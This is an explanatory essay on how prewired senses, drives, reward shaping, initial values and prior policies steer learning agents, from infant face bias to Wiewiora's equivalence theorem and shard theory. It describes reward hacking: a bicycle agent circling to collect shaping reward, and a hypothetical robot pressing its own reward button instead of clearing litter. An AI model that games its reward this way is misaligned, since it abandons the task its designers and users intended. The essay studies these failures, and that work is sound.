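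Besides the mover-event detector, Ullman and colleagues built in tracking, the association between hands and faces, and a ready-made face detector, so the mover-event detector did not produce the two difficult concepts alone. They leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn this sensitivity early from something simpler. The comparison between cues is still good evidence that the mover-event detector mattered, because the researchers gave each method the same task of choosing patches. Even a hand detector trained on videos of a person's own moving hands did much worse. At the setting where it found 2% of freely moving hands, only about 15% of its reports were correct, compared with 97% for the hand detector trained on mover events.

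The program learned without reward and without acting in the scenes it watched. The mover detector selected the program's examples and so influenced what it learned. In a different world, the detector would have selected different examples. Ullman and colleagues predict that infants who saw an artificial device cause enough mover events would start to treat the device somewhat like a hand.

### What newborns look at

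Human infants may have a similar bias towards faces. The psychologists Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed in 1991 that a simple mechanism present at birth turns infants towards faces, and that a separate system then learns from what they see. Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, describe the likely mechanism as a detector beneath the cortex that responds to face-like arrangements and directs attention, for example by moving the eyes. The cortex then receives more images of faces and learns about them faster. Aru and Vicente cite studies that report this preference in newborns and in fetuses during the last third of pregnancy.

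*The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack, 2020) reports that researchers first saw newborns' apparent preference for faces using three dots arranged like two eyes and a mouth. The later experiments it describes suggested that newborns attend to any pattern with more in its upper half, and that this develops into a preference for faces over the first months. Aru and Vicente, however, cite evidence that newborns prefer faces to other objects with a similar arrangement. In both accounts a built-in detector influences early learning, but they disagree about how specific to faces it is at birth.

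A crude face detector could be enough because of what infants usually see. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues describe studies in which infants wore head-mounted cameras. In the first year, the infants saw relatively few different faces, usually close up and therefore large. A newborn that turned towards any large top-heavy pattern would often look at a parent. As the children grew, faces took up less of their view and hands took up more, so changes in their bodies and abilities also changed what they could learn from.

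Even weak senses might help an agent learn. Newborns have blurry vision, and Lungarella and colleagues describe a theory that this protects them from taking in more information than they can handle. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues point to a similar result in machine learning, where image-recognition networks performed better if their training began with blurred pictures. A designer could therefore steer a learner by limiting a sensor at first and improving it later.

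These findings can't establish how much of human attention is built in. Newborns also prefer speech to other sounds, but they may have learned part of this preference from what they heard in the womb, as Zaadnoordijk and colleagues note.

### What a reward cannot teach

The Fungus Eater with a disconnected Geiger counter already showed that senses can limit what a reward achieves. A second example puts a number on the loss. Suppose half the fungi on the robot's planet are edible and half are poisonous, in random order. An edible fungus gives a reward of 10 and a poisonous one costs 4. If the robot's sensors register the two kinds identically, it has to treat them alike. Eating every fungus brings an average of

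½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3

per fungus, while eating none brings 0, so the robot does best by eating everything. A robot that can tell the two kinds apart eats only the edible ones. It gets 10 from half the fungi and 0 from the rest, for an average of 5.

A designer might try to close this gap by making poison hurt more. If the penalty rises from 4 to 20, the first robot would lose an average of 5 on every fungus it ate, so it stops eating altogether. A milder penalty leaves it eating everything. The designer can choose any penalty between these and still never get a robot that eats edible fungi and leaves poisonous ones. In symbols, if states *s*₁ and *s*₂ produce the same observation *o*, and the robot acts only on its present observation, then

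π(eat | s₁) = π(eat | s₂) = π(eat | o)

where π is the policy, which gives the probability of eating. The reward does not appear in this equation. It can change the probability on the right, but it can't make the two on the left differ.

The value of a better sensor depends on what fraction of the planet's fungi are poisonous. If that fraction is *q*, the robot that can tell poisonous fungi from edible ones averages 10(1 − *q*) per fungus. The robot that can't averages 10 − 14*q*, or 0 if that is negative, since it can refuse to eat. The gap is largest when *q* is 5/7, where the better sensor adds about 2.9 per fungus. The sensor makes little difference if almost all the fungi are edible or almost all are poisonous.

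Real robots run into the same difficulty. Pfeifer and Bongard describe a flock of robots that a researcher named Kunz built for a public science fair. Their cameras had low resolution, so he wrapped the robots in brightly coloured tape to help them recognise one another. The flock worked in a test the night before. At the fair, many children wore clothes in the same colours, and some of the robots left the flock and headed for the edge of the arena, where the children were standing. The flocking rules had not changed, but the features the robots used no longer distinguished a child from another robot.

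An agent that cannot tell two things apart can sometimes still do its task, though less well, as with the fungi that were worth eating on average. *Clustering objects with robots that do not compute* describes robots that had to gather objects into a cluster. Each robot could detect only whether something was in its direct line of sight, not how far away it was, and it could neither remember earlier readings nor do arithmetic. Controllers produced by simulated evolution solved the task even when the robots could not tell an object from another robot, but the robots did significantly better when they could.

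An agent with memory can sometimes overcome the limit. Suppose the fungi grow in patches of ten, all of the same kind. The robot can eat the first fungus and continue only if it was edible. It averages 3 on the first fungus and 5 on each of the other nine, or 4.8 overall, although the two kinds still look identical. The robot must remember the reward or the taste, and the penalty then works partly as a sensor, because it indicates what the rest of the patch is like. If the two kinds are scattered at random, remembering earlier meals doesn't help.

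Another cue can separate the two kinds of fungus. Poisonous ones might grow only in shade, or feel softer when the robot pushes them. A reward can then teach the robot to notice the shade or to push each fungus before eating it. The limit therefore applies to everything the agent can use to tell two situations apart, including its camera, its memory and what it can find out by acting.

Drives also matter, because senses determine which behaviours are possible and reward selects among them. A robot with perfect sensors has no reason to avoid poisonous fungi if it receives a reward of 10 for both poisonous and edible ones. If poisonous fungi earned the higher reward, the same sensors would help it find them. Aru and Vicente describe an experiment by their own group in which a subordinate agent competed for food with a dominant one. Trained with reward, the subordinate mostly learned to take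 food when the dominant agent was not observing the food and to leave it otherwise. Reward could teach this only because the information available to the subordinate differed between the two cases, but that information alone would not have led it to take the food.

### Whether a pull towards faces is a drive

A defender of drives can accept the argument about fungi and still dispute the evidence from infants. They could argue that a circuit that forces attention onto faces assigns value to looking at faces, which makes it a kind of drive. Byrnes's steering subsystem would be a natural place for such a circuit. Aru and Vicente give this argument some support when they write that innate biases make people "more intrinsically motivated to learn about other humans". A drive towards faces would then resemble curiosity about people.

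Whether this is right depends on what the circuit's signal does. A drive can lead a learner to repeat whatever brought the face into view, but a reflex that turns the eyes towards a face need not. An experimenter could test this by showing a newborn a face whenever it kicked one leg. If seeing a face is rewarding, the infant should kick more often. If the circuit only turns the eyes, the infant should look at each face without learning to kick for it. The test would have to take place before the infant had learned to associate faces with milk or comfort.

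A robot with a reflex to look at faces will look at any face that comes into view, even one on a poster, but the reflex gives it no reason to go and find one. A robot that receives reward for seeing faces may also learn to follow people around, call out to them, or stay in front of a poster. Such a drive can produce useful skills that the designer didn't think of, but also unwanted ways of getting the reward.

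The mover detector is harder to count as a drive. Ullman and colleagues call its output an internal teaching signal, and it does direct learning, but it marks an image as a likely example of a hand without marking the event as good for the program. Pfeifer and colleagues reserve the term explicit value system for signals that result from an agent's own actions, and the program took no actions while watching the videos. They also allow for implicit values, as when an observer calls a rule for learning correlations valuable to an agent because it is useful. In that looser sense, almost any helpful piece of design would count as a value, and the claim that drives steer the learner would be much less informative.

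If the circuit for faces turns out to be a drive, the evidence from newborns supports steering by drives at least as much as steering by prewired senses. The evidence from the Didabots and the poisonous fungi would still hold, because moving an infrared sensor doesn't create a signal that marks anything as good or bad, and a robot that can't tell two fungi apart has the same problem whatever its drives are.

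## The case that drives and starting knowledge are interchangeable

Whether a newborn's pull towards faces is a drive or starting knowledge would matter less if the newborn behaved the same either way. For one family of rewards, a simple learner provably does. If a designer removes the reward and writes the same information into the learner's starting values, the learner will choose each act with the same probability throughout its life as it would have with the reward. The proof dates from 2003, but the rewards come from an earlier attempt to fix a common problem with extra rewards.

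### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle balanced while riding it to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it receives anything, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called shaping. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting reward on each lap while heading towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

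Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of positions with a goal at one end. Each move earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1. If later rewards count as much as early ones, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that goes to the goal.

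The remedy is to subtract the 3 whenever the bicycle moves back. A step forward and a step back then give a net loss of 2, as they did before the designer added anything.

### Why the extra reward cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer assigns each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

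F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Every policy that was best without the extra reward is still best with it, and the extra reward creates no new best policies.

To see why, add up the extra reward over three steps, discounting each step as the agent's return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

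The potentials of *s*₁ and *s*₂ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the agent never stops, the first term shrinks towards zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The second term depends only on where the agent started, so the extra reward changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and can't change which policy is best. Klassen points out that it also preserves policies that are nearly best.

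The rule lets the designer choose any potential, and a good choice can make learning much faster. Klassen describes a test on a grid in which each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Since an agent makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per move, the researchers set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square ten moves away had a potential of −12.5, which is minus a fair estimate of the number of attempts needed to reach the goal. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, the expected reward plus future value is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every worse action.

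*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. A hunger drive that adds a reward of 2 for every fungus is one of these other changes, because a robot that eats, walks away and returns to eat again keeps all the added reward.

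### Wiewiora's theorem

A potential is a guess about how good each state is, and a learner's starting values are similar guesses. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner uses the guess in the same way whether it is given as a potential or as starting values.

His proof concerns Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each act *a* in each state *s*. The entry estimates the return that will follow. After taking act *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in *s*′, the agent computes an error:

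error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over the acts *a*′ available in the new state. The agent then multiplies this error by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to Q(s, a).

Suppose two states, A and B, have potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and the world gives no reward. One learner starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but each entry in its table starts at the potential of its state, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. Both move from A to B.

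The shaped learner receives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Its best entry at B is 0, so its error is 0.9, and its value for the move rises by 0.45. The other learner receives no reward, but its best entry at B is 1. Its error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so its value for the move also rises by 0.45.

Both learners then move back from B to A. The shaped learner receives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and the best entry at A is now 0.45, so its error is −1 + 0.9 × 0.45 − 0 = −0.595. The other learner's error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.45 − 1, which is also −0.595. Their entries for this move become about −0.30 and 0.70. Both entries have changed by the same amount, so they still differ by 1, the potential of B.

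The general proof follows the same pattern. Assume that every entry in the second learner's table, Q′, has so far stayed exactly Φ(s) above the matching entry in the first learner's table. Its next error is then

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The potential of *s*′ is the same whichever act the agent might take there, so it can come outside the maximum:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

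This is the shaped learner's error, so if the tables differ by exactly Φ before an update, they also differ by exactly Φ after it. Since they differ by Φ at the start, they differ by Φ after every update.

The proof assumes that both learners have the same experiences, which would be unlikely if they behaved differently. Wiewiora shows that they behave the same if the agent chooses by comparing the values of the acts in its present state, because raising all of those values by the same amount doesn't change how they compare. Almost all common rules for choosing acts work this way, including always taking the act with the highest value and doing so with occasional random exceptions. A robot that went to sleep whenever its best value fell below 0.5 would break the condition. In the example, the second learner could still be awake at B, with a value of 0.70, when the first was asleep.

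The potential also has to be the same for every act in a state. The Fungus Eater that started with an inflated estimate for fungus had a different kind of bias, because its estimate favoured one path over another at the same fork. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe an extension in which the potential also depends on the act, but the agent must then add that potential back whenever it chooses. Suppose ore is worth 1, fungus is worth 0, and the robot counts only immediate reward. To encourage mining, the designer gives ore a potential of 5. The extra reward for taking ore is then −5, and its learned value settles at −4, below fungus. Unless the robot adds the 5 back when it chooses, it will avoid ore.

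In every environment that meets these conditions, Wiewiora's two Q-learners behave alike at every stage of learning. This result is stronger than the resemblance between Toda's ore-only robot and a robot with a hunger drive, because those two robots behaved differently late in life. Wiewiora concludes that a designer working with a table should set the starting values and leave the rewards alone.

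### When a good drive meets bad starting values

If shaping rewards and starting values do the same job, they should be able to interfere with each other. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) reports this interference in a Q-learner that started in one corner of a 25-by-25 grid, with a goal in the opposite corner. The shaping used the ideal potential, so the reward after each move indicated whether the move was good. When all the starting values were 0, the agent learned the route quickly. When they were all 1 or all −1, it hadn't settled on the route after 100,000 steps.

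High starting values make every act the agent tries look disappointing compared with those it hasn't tried, so it works through all of them, possibly many times. With low starting values, even a poor act looks better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat whichever one it tried first.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except those where the task ends. Suppose γ is 0.95, all the starting values are 1 and ordinary moves bring no reward. An ordinary move then produces a misleading error of 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05. Lowering these potentials by 1 adds 0.05 to the reward for each move, which cancels the error. By Wiewiora's theorem, this is the same as lowering the starting values from 1 to 0. They also tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with different constants on a grid with a reward only at the goal. Only the constant that matched the starting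 values let the agent learn the best route within 250,000 steps.

### A prior policy as a reward

A designer can also supply knowledge as a prior policy, a set of action probabilities that the agent starts from and may pay a penalty for leaving. Developers use a penalty of this kind when they train language models with reward. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026), which calls the prior a default policy, subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step. The size of the penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities π have moved from the prior probabilities π₀. For a single choice among acts with values Q(a), the agent maximises

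Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short derivation of the best policy. Define

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives Q(a) = β log[π\*(a)/π₀(a)] + β log Z. Putting that into the agent's objective turns it into

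β log Z − β Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π\*(a)]

The agent can't affect the first term. The sum in the second is the divergence of π from π\*, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The agent therefore does best by adopting π\*, which means choosing each act with probability proportional to its prior times exp(value/β).

The formula treats the prior exactly as it would treat a reward. Since π₀(a) is the same as exp(log π₀(a)), the agent chooses in proportion to

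exp([Q(a) + β log π₀(a)] / β)

An agent with no prior preference among acts would behave the same as one with prior π₀ if its designer added β log π₀(a) to the value of each act a. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) includes the logarithm of the prior alongside the reward in its objective from the start.

Suppose a Fungus Eater's prior gives fungus a probability of 0.9 and ore 0.1, and β is 1. The bonus is log 0.9, or about −0.1, for fungus and log 0.1, or about −2.3, for ore. Ore therefore needs about 2.2 more reward than fungus for the robot to choose the two equally often. If ore's reward is 1 higher than fungus's, the robot takes ore 23% of the time, and if it is 4 higher, about 86% of the time. If β is 10, ore needs about 22 more reward for the robot to choose the two equally often. If the prior gives ore a probability of exactly 0, the logarithm is minus infinity and no finite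 reward will make the robot take ore.

The exchange also works for long sequences of acts. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) shows that a designer can replace a prior π₀ with another prior π₁ and keep the same best policy by adding β log[π₀(a)/π₁(a)] to the reward for each act a. Both priors must give every act a nonzero probability.

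A prior can also replace a drive such as hunger that changes the best policy, which goes further than Wiewiora's theorem. A designer could work out the best policy for a robot with a hunger drive on a particular planet, then give that policy as a prior to a second robot that receives no reward. The second robot has nothing to gain by departing from its prior, so it behaves exactly like the first. If the fungus they eat begins to grow somewhere else, the first robot can learn a new route because eating still brings reward, but the second keeps following the old one. A prior over actions can therefore replace a drive in a known environment, but a drive can also produce suitable actions in an environment its designer never saw.

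Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, avoids some of this difficulty by placing the prior on what the agent will sense. An agent that "prefers" a full battery assigns a high prior probability to sensing one, and it chooses acts that it expects to lead to probable sensations. The logarithm of that probability serves as a reward. If a full battery has a prior probability of 0.9 and an empty one 0.1, the logarithms again differ by about 2.2. The theory adds a separate term that favours acts expected to yield information. Expressing both preferences and beliefs as probabilities doesn't make them interchangeable, though. If experience could revise this prior like any other belief, a robot that often ran low on charge would come to expect an empty battery and stop looking for a charger. Designers usually hold the prior fixed for that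 reason, which makes it function as a drive.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

Wiewiora's theorem does not cover most drives a designer would want to install, because those drives are meant to change what the agent finally does. The bicycle's first reward did this by accident. Starting values could not reproduce its effect permanently, because a learner that got no reward for circling would eventually learn not to expect any.

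Even a reward of the right form can change the best policy when a task ends, because the sum over N steps left the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first gives no reward and the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. But their potentials are 1,000 and 10, respectively. From a state with potential 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

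Starting values can't cause this mistake. The agent takes no actions after a run ends, so a learner fixes the value of a final state at 0, and a designer can't raise it. Grześ restores the agreement by setting the potential to 0 wherever a run stops, even if it stops only because time is up.

That repair can create a new problem for a learner with limited time. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grids, every move earned a reward of -1 and the starting values were 0, so their method lowered the potentials by 20. Because the potential had to return to 0 at the end of a run, the agent received a shaping reward between 19 and 20 wherever it stopped, even in a square where it had merely run out of time. Some agents kept returning to such a square and never learned the route, while others learned it very quickly.

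Function approximation causes a different failure. Most modern agents have too many states for a table, so they estimate values with a neural network, in which changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. A designer therefore can't simply raise each state's starting value by the right amount. Müller and Kudenko add that training can change the network's values for states the agent has never visited, so a state's starting value may be lost before the agent reaches it. A shaping reward doesn't have this problem, because the agent receives it on reaching the state.

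The reward can also include distinctions that the agent's representation leaves out. Suppose a Fungus Eater with grey vision can't tell two valleys apart, but its designer knows that only one leads to fungus. The valleys share one entry in the robot's representation, so they can't have different starting values. The designer can still give them different potentials, and so different rewards for entering them. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might help agents with restricted representations this way, but left the analysis to others.

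Shaping helped in tests with neural networks, but less predictably than the theory for tables would suggest. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They used the car's speed as the potential, an imperfect guide because the car must slow down to turn round. Of the constants they tried, only 0 and 1 produced agents that solved the task reliably, and 1 worked best, exactly offsetting the penalty of 1 per step. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents performed very poorly with every positive constant.

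Wiewiora's proof also requires the potential to stay the same throughout learning. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, by Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), used a multiple of the learner's current value estimate as the potential, so the extra reward changed as the agent learned. They report that no fixed potential would produce the same updates, which means no set of starting values would either. The method improved scores on a set of 40 Atari games. Their proof that learning converges covers only small multiples, below about 0.005 when γ is 0.99, but scores were best with a multiple of about 2, so the evidence that the method works at that setting is experimental.

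### Biases that fade and biases that last

The two equivalences suggest that biases can also be sorted by whether enough experience will remove their influence. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues note that an agent with a prior policy reaches the same final values from any bounded starting values, but the prior policy remains part of the formula for the best policy. Some drives and some kinds of starting knowledge lose their influence with experience, while others keep it.

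| | Influence on choices fades | Influence on choices lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Reward for getting closer to fungus, with a matching charge for moving away | Reward of 2 for every fungus eaten |
| Starting knowledge | High starting values for states near fungus | Penalty for leaving a prior policy that favours fungus |

The Fungus Eater's inflated estimate for fungus stopped affecting its choices after sixteen meals, but with a prior of 0.9 to 0.1 and β at 1, the less favored action would still need 2.2 extra reward to offset the prior after 16,000 meals. With potential-based shaping, the agent receives the extra reward all its life, but the reward's influence fades as the learned values come to include the later deductions that cancel it. A robot's fixed sensors and features are also lasting biases, because practice cannot reconnect a Geiger counter.

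A designer can make a lasting bias fade by weakening it on a schedule. Behboudian and colleagues do this with advice from a person or another agent. Their method pushes the agent's choices towards the advice early in learning, then reduces the push to zero. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning and misleading advice did no permanent harm.

It can be hard to tell in advance which kind of bias a designer has built. Behboudian and colleagues developed their method after finding a flaw in an earlier one, which learned a potential from advice while the agent was learning. Its inventors had claimed that it left the best policy unchanged if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues proved that it didn't, and showed that bad advice could permanently leave the agent with a worse policy. When they corrected the method, the advice no longer had a permanent effect, but it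 didn't speed up learning either.

A fading bias can still do damage while it lasts, especially if the designer's knowledge comes from watching someone else. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, consider a robot that learns to walk down a hallway by choosing large or small steps. When it is unsteady, the right step depends on something the robot can't observe but its demonstrators could. At the start of the hallway, the true value of the robot's state is 5.5 if it is steady and 5.0 if it isn't, so a good potential rewards it for becoming steady. Values calculated from a skilled demonstrator's records are 10 in both cases, so a potential based on them wouldn't reward the robot for steadying itself. Values from a clumsy demonstrator's records are −42 for steady and −23 for unsteady, so the robot would receive a penalty of 19 for regaining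 its balance. With unlimited practice it would still learn to walk steadily, but it might fall many times first.

Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating the highest value that the records allow for each state and using it as the potential. These estimates tend to be optimistic, which encourages the robot to explore. Estimates that are too pessimistic can stop a bias from ever fading, as with the Fungus Eater that never tried ore.

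Some learners need a bias that lasts. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird would probably have gone back to nearly starving if its novelty reward had worn off. Li and colleagues point to successful robots and self-driving systems whose designers used shaping rewards that don't cancel. Designers who use such rewards give up the guarantee that experience will correct a badly chosen one, so a learner can end up like the bicycle, circling its starting point because that earns reward.

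## The case that learned concepts decide what a drive comes to mean

A designer can work out which behaviour a reward favours without knowing what the agent will come to want. A child who gets a sweet each time she cycles to her grandmother's house might come to want sweets, cycling or her grandmother's company, since her experience fits all three. Some theorists argue that which of these she comes to want depends on the concepts she has when she gets the sweet, so that the same drive can produce different desires in different learners.

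Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed this idea in 2022 under the name shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the process that identifies which earlier thoughts and acts led to a reward, then strengthens the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Repeated rewards build up a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those that formed it. The shard in this example is about friendship, although the reward circuit responded to a smile.

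Pope and Turner describe decisions as a kind of bidding among shards. A child's juice shard supports plans that the child expects to lead to juice and opposes plans that don't. Because the shard relies on what the child knows, a child who learns that a shop sells juice may start asking to go there, although no visit there has ever led to a reward.

### What a reward changes

Turner's main target is the assumption that a trained agent tries to get as much reward as it can. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) deals with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, changes each adjustable weight *w* in the policy by

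Δw = α × R × (slope of log π(a | s) with respect to w)

Here α is the learning rate, R is the reward that followed, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took. The reward only sets the size and direction of the change. It isn't an input to the policy, and the rule doesn't require the policy to represent it.

An agent's concepts affect what it learns from a reward because the slope depends on the agent's features. Suppose a robot faces a piece of litter in a room with blue walls, and gets a reward of 1 if it grabs and 0 if it does nothing. It multiplies how strongly it registers litter by one weight and how strongly it registers blue by another, then adds the results to get a score. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of grabbing, and higher scores raise the chance along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Both weights start at 0.

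One robot registers litter at a strength of 1 and blue at 0.2. Another registers litter at 0.2 and blue at 1. Each reward raises the weights in proportion to these strengths, so one robot learns mostly about litter and the other mostly about blue. By the time each robot's larger weight has reached 3 and its smaller one 0.6, they grab with these probabilities:

| Scene | Robot that mainly registers litter | Robot that mainly registers blue |
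|---|---|---|
| Litter in a blue room, as in training | 96% | 96% |
| Litter in a white room | 95% | 53% |
| Blue room with no litter | 53% | 95% |

The robots had the same reward and learning rule, and a trainer watching them in the blue room could not have told them apart. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and in this example the agent's existing features determine which grooves form.

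Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. For example, when the robots made their first rewarded grab, their weight for blue was 0, so the colour of the walls hadn't affected the choice. The reward strengthened that weight anyway, because the robots were registering blue at the time.

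### Being trained by reward and seeking it

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A robot of this kind would press its own reward button and leave the litter on the floor. An agent can earn a lot of reward in training without being a reward optimizer.

His main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts credit assignment picks out, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or that the evening will be fun. The person comes to want pizza and company. But if the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened that thought and made them a little more interested in reward for its own sake.

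The litter robot's trainer presses a button to deliver each reward. Turner argues that if the robot eventually works out what the button does, this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, since past rewards strengthened its handling of litter. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would make it care more about buttons and less about litter.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours an agent whether it seeks reward, the goal or red things. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

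Another objection comes from proofs that certain algorithms must find the policy with the most reward. Turner answers that these proofs assume the agent explores everything. A real agent that tried every possible act would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take a very rewarding drug they had never tried.

Turner also considers whether an agent might think about reward from the start, and whether training might then strengthen that thought. He replies that there is no more reason to expect this than to expect the agent to start by thinking about blue walls. That reply is reasonable for a robot that begins with no concepts, but not for an agent that has already read about reward. Turner has since withdrawn a related argument because language models learn the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

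In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question the essay prompted, reports that the writer Gwern disputes the essay's conclusion for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that plans using a model of its future rewards seems especially likely to be an exception.

Byrnes argues that even a planner of this kind need not aim at reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he pictures an agent with desires and a demon that edits them whenever they don't match the reward. The agent plans with its own learned estimates, which it attaches to things it has concepts of, such as food or friendship. Together, the agent and demon tend to maximise reward, but the agent may never think about reward.

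The evidence from humans is mixed. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Byrnes thinks that almost everyone has some desire for reward, but almost no one cares only about reward. Both warn that pleasure may not be the same thing as the brain's reward signal. If the two are close, humans show that learners can come to want reward itself along with other things.

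### Why a hard-wired circuit can't find a learned concept

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues against the idea that people care about their friends and fear death because evolution built in a circuit that detects thoughts of friends or death and responds with reward or fear. He starts with a designer who wants an AI to value trees, and so wants a reward function that looks inside the AI's model of the world and counts the trees the AI believes exist. The designer can't write this function before training, because no one knows yet which parts of the network will represent trees or how.

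Genes face the same difficulty. They can specify a circuit attached to the retina, such as a detector for cute faces, because the retina's cells are in a predictable place. But the concept of death forms during a person's life, in whatever neurons happen to learn it. Turner concludes that genes can't directly connect a reaction to that concept, or to others such as status, cheating or family.

Turner argues against the idea that brains develop so similarly that each concept reliably forms in the same place. People who are blind from birth use brain areas differently from sighted people, so a circuit that checked the usual place for thoughts about people would miss them, yet blind people still care about others. This counts against a fixed location but not against every way of finding a concept, and Turner allows for that. His own estimate of the chance that genes have access to several interesting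 mental events was 4%, then 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and finally 3%.

Byrnes uses the same reasoning to explain why brains process sensory information twice. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird is diving at them. A mouse's visual cortex may or may not learn to recognise such shapes, and genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons would do so. The escape reaction therefore needs its own detector, built from fixed circuits in the brainstem. Byrnes points to similar pairs for taste and smell. In fruit flies, too, odour signals go both to a region that learns and to one with fixed responses.

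Byrnes thinks an engineer would build in the same duplication, though some writers see it as clumsy design. He argues that a system that learns its own features can't supply a stable input to a circuit designed before learning starts. The Fungus Eater would have this problem if its designer wired a hunger reflex to one unit of an untrained network and hoped the unit would come to represent fungus.

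Turner's critics think he makes the problem look harder than it is. One commenter on the essay suggested that genes could specify a few rough examples of a thing, along with a search for the neurons that respond most strongly to them. Turner accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts it would work. Another commenter pointed to newly hatched chicks, which follow the first large moving thing they see. That thing is nearly always a parent, and the chick soon learns to recognise that particular parent. But a chick that sees a person at the critical time may follow the person.

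Turner replies that imprinting doesn't refute his argument, because it starts from something the eyes can detect. The disagreement is partly about what counts as access. The chick's genes don't locate its concept of a parent, but they reliably produce an attachment to a parent in normal conditions. A designer needs to know how that happens, whether or not it counts as access.

Another reply in the same discussion partly explains this. Animals regulated hunger and responded to danger long before they had a cortex, so evolution could have connected new learning areas to these older systems. If the cortex learns to predict what the body is about to do, the concepts it uses to do so become linked to the body's reactions without any gene specifying where those concepts are located. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this possibility but asked for evidence that it applies to abstract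 concepts.

### From sugar on the tongue to wanting cake

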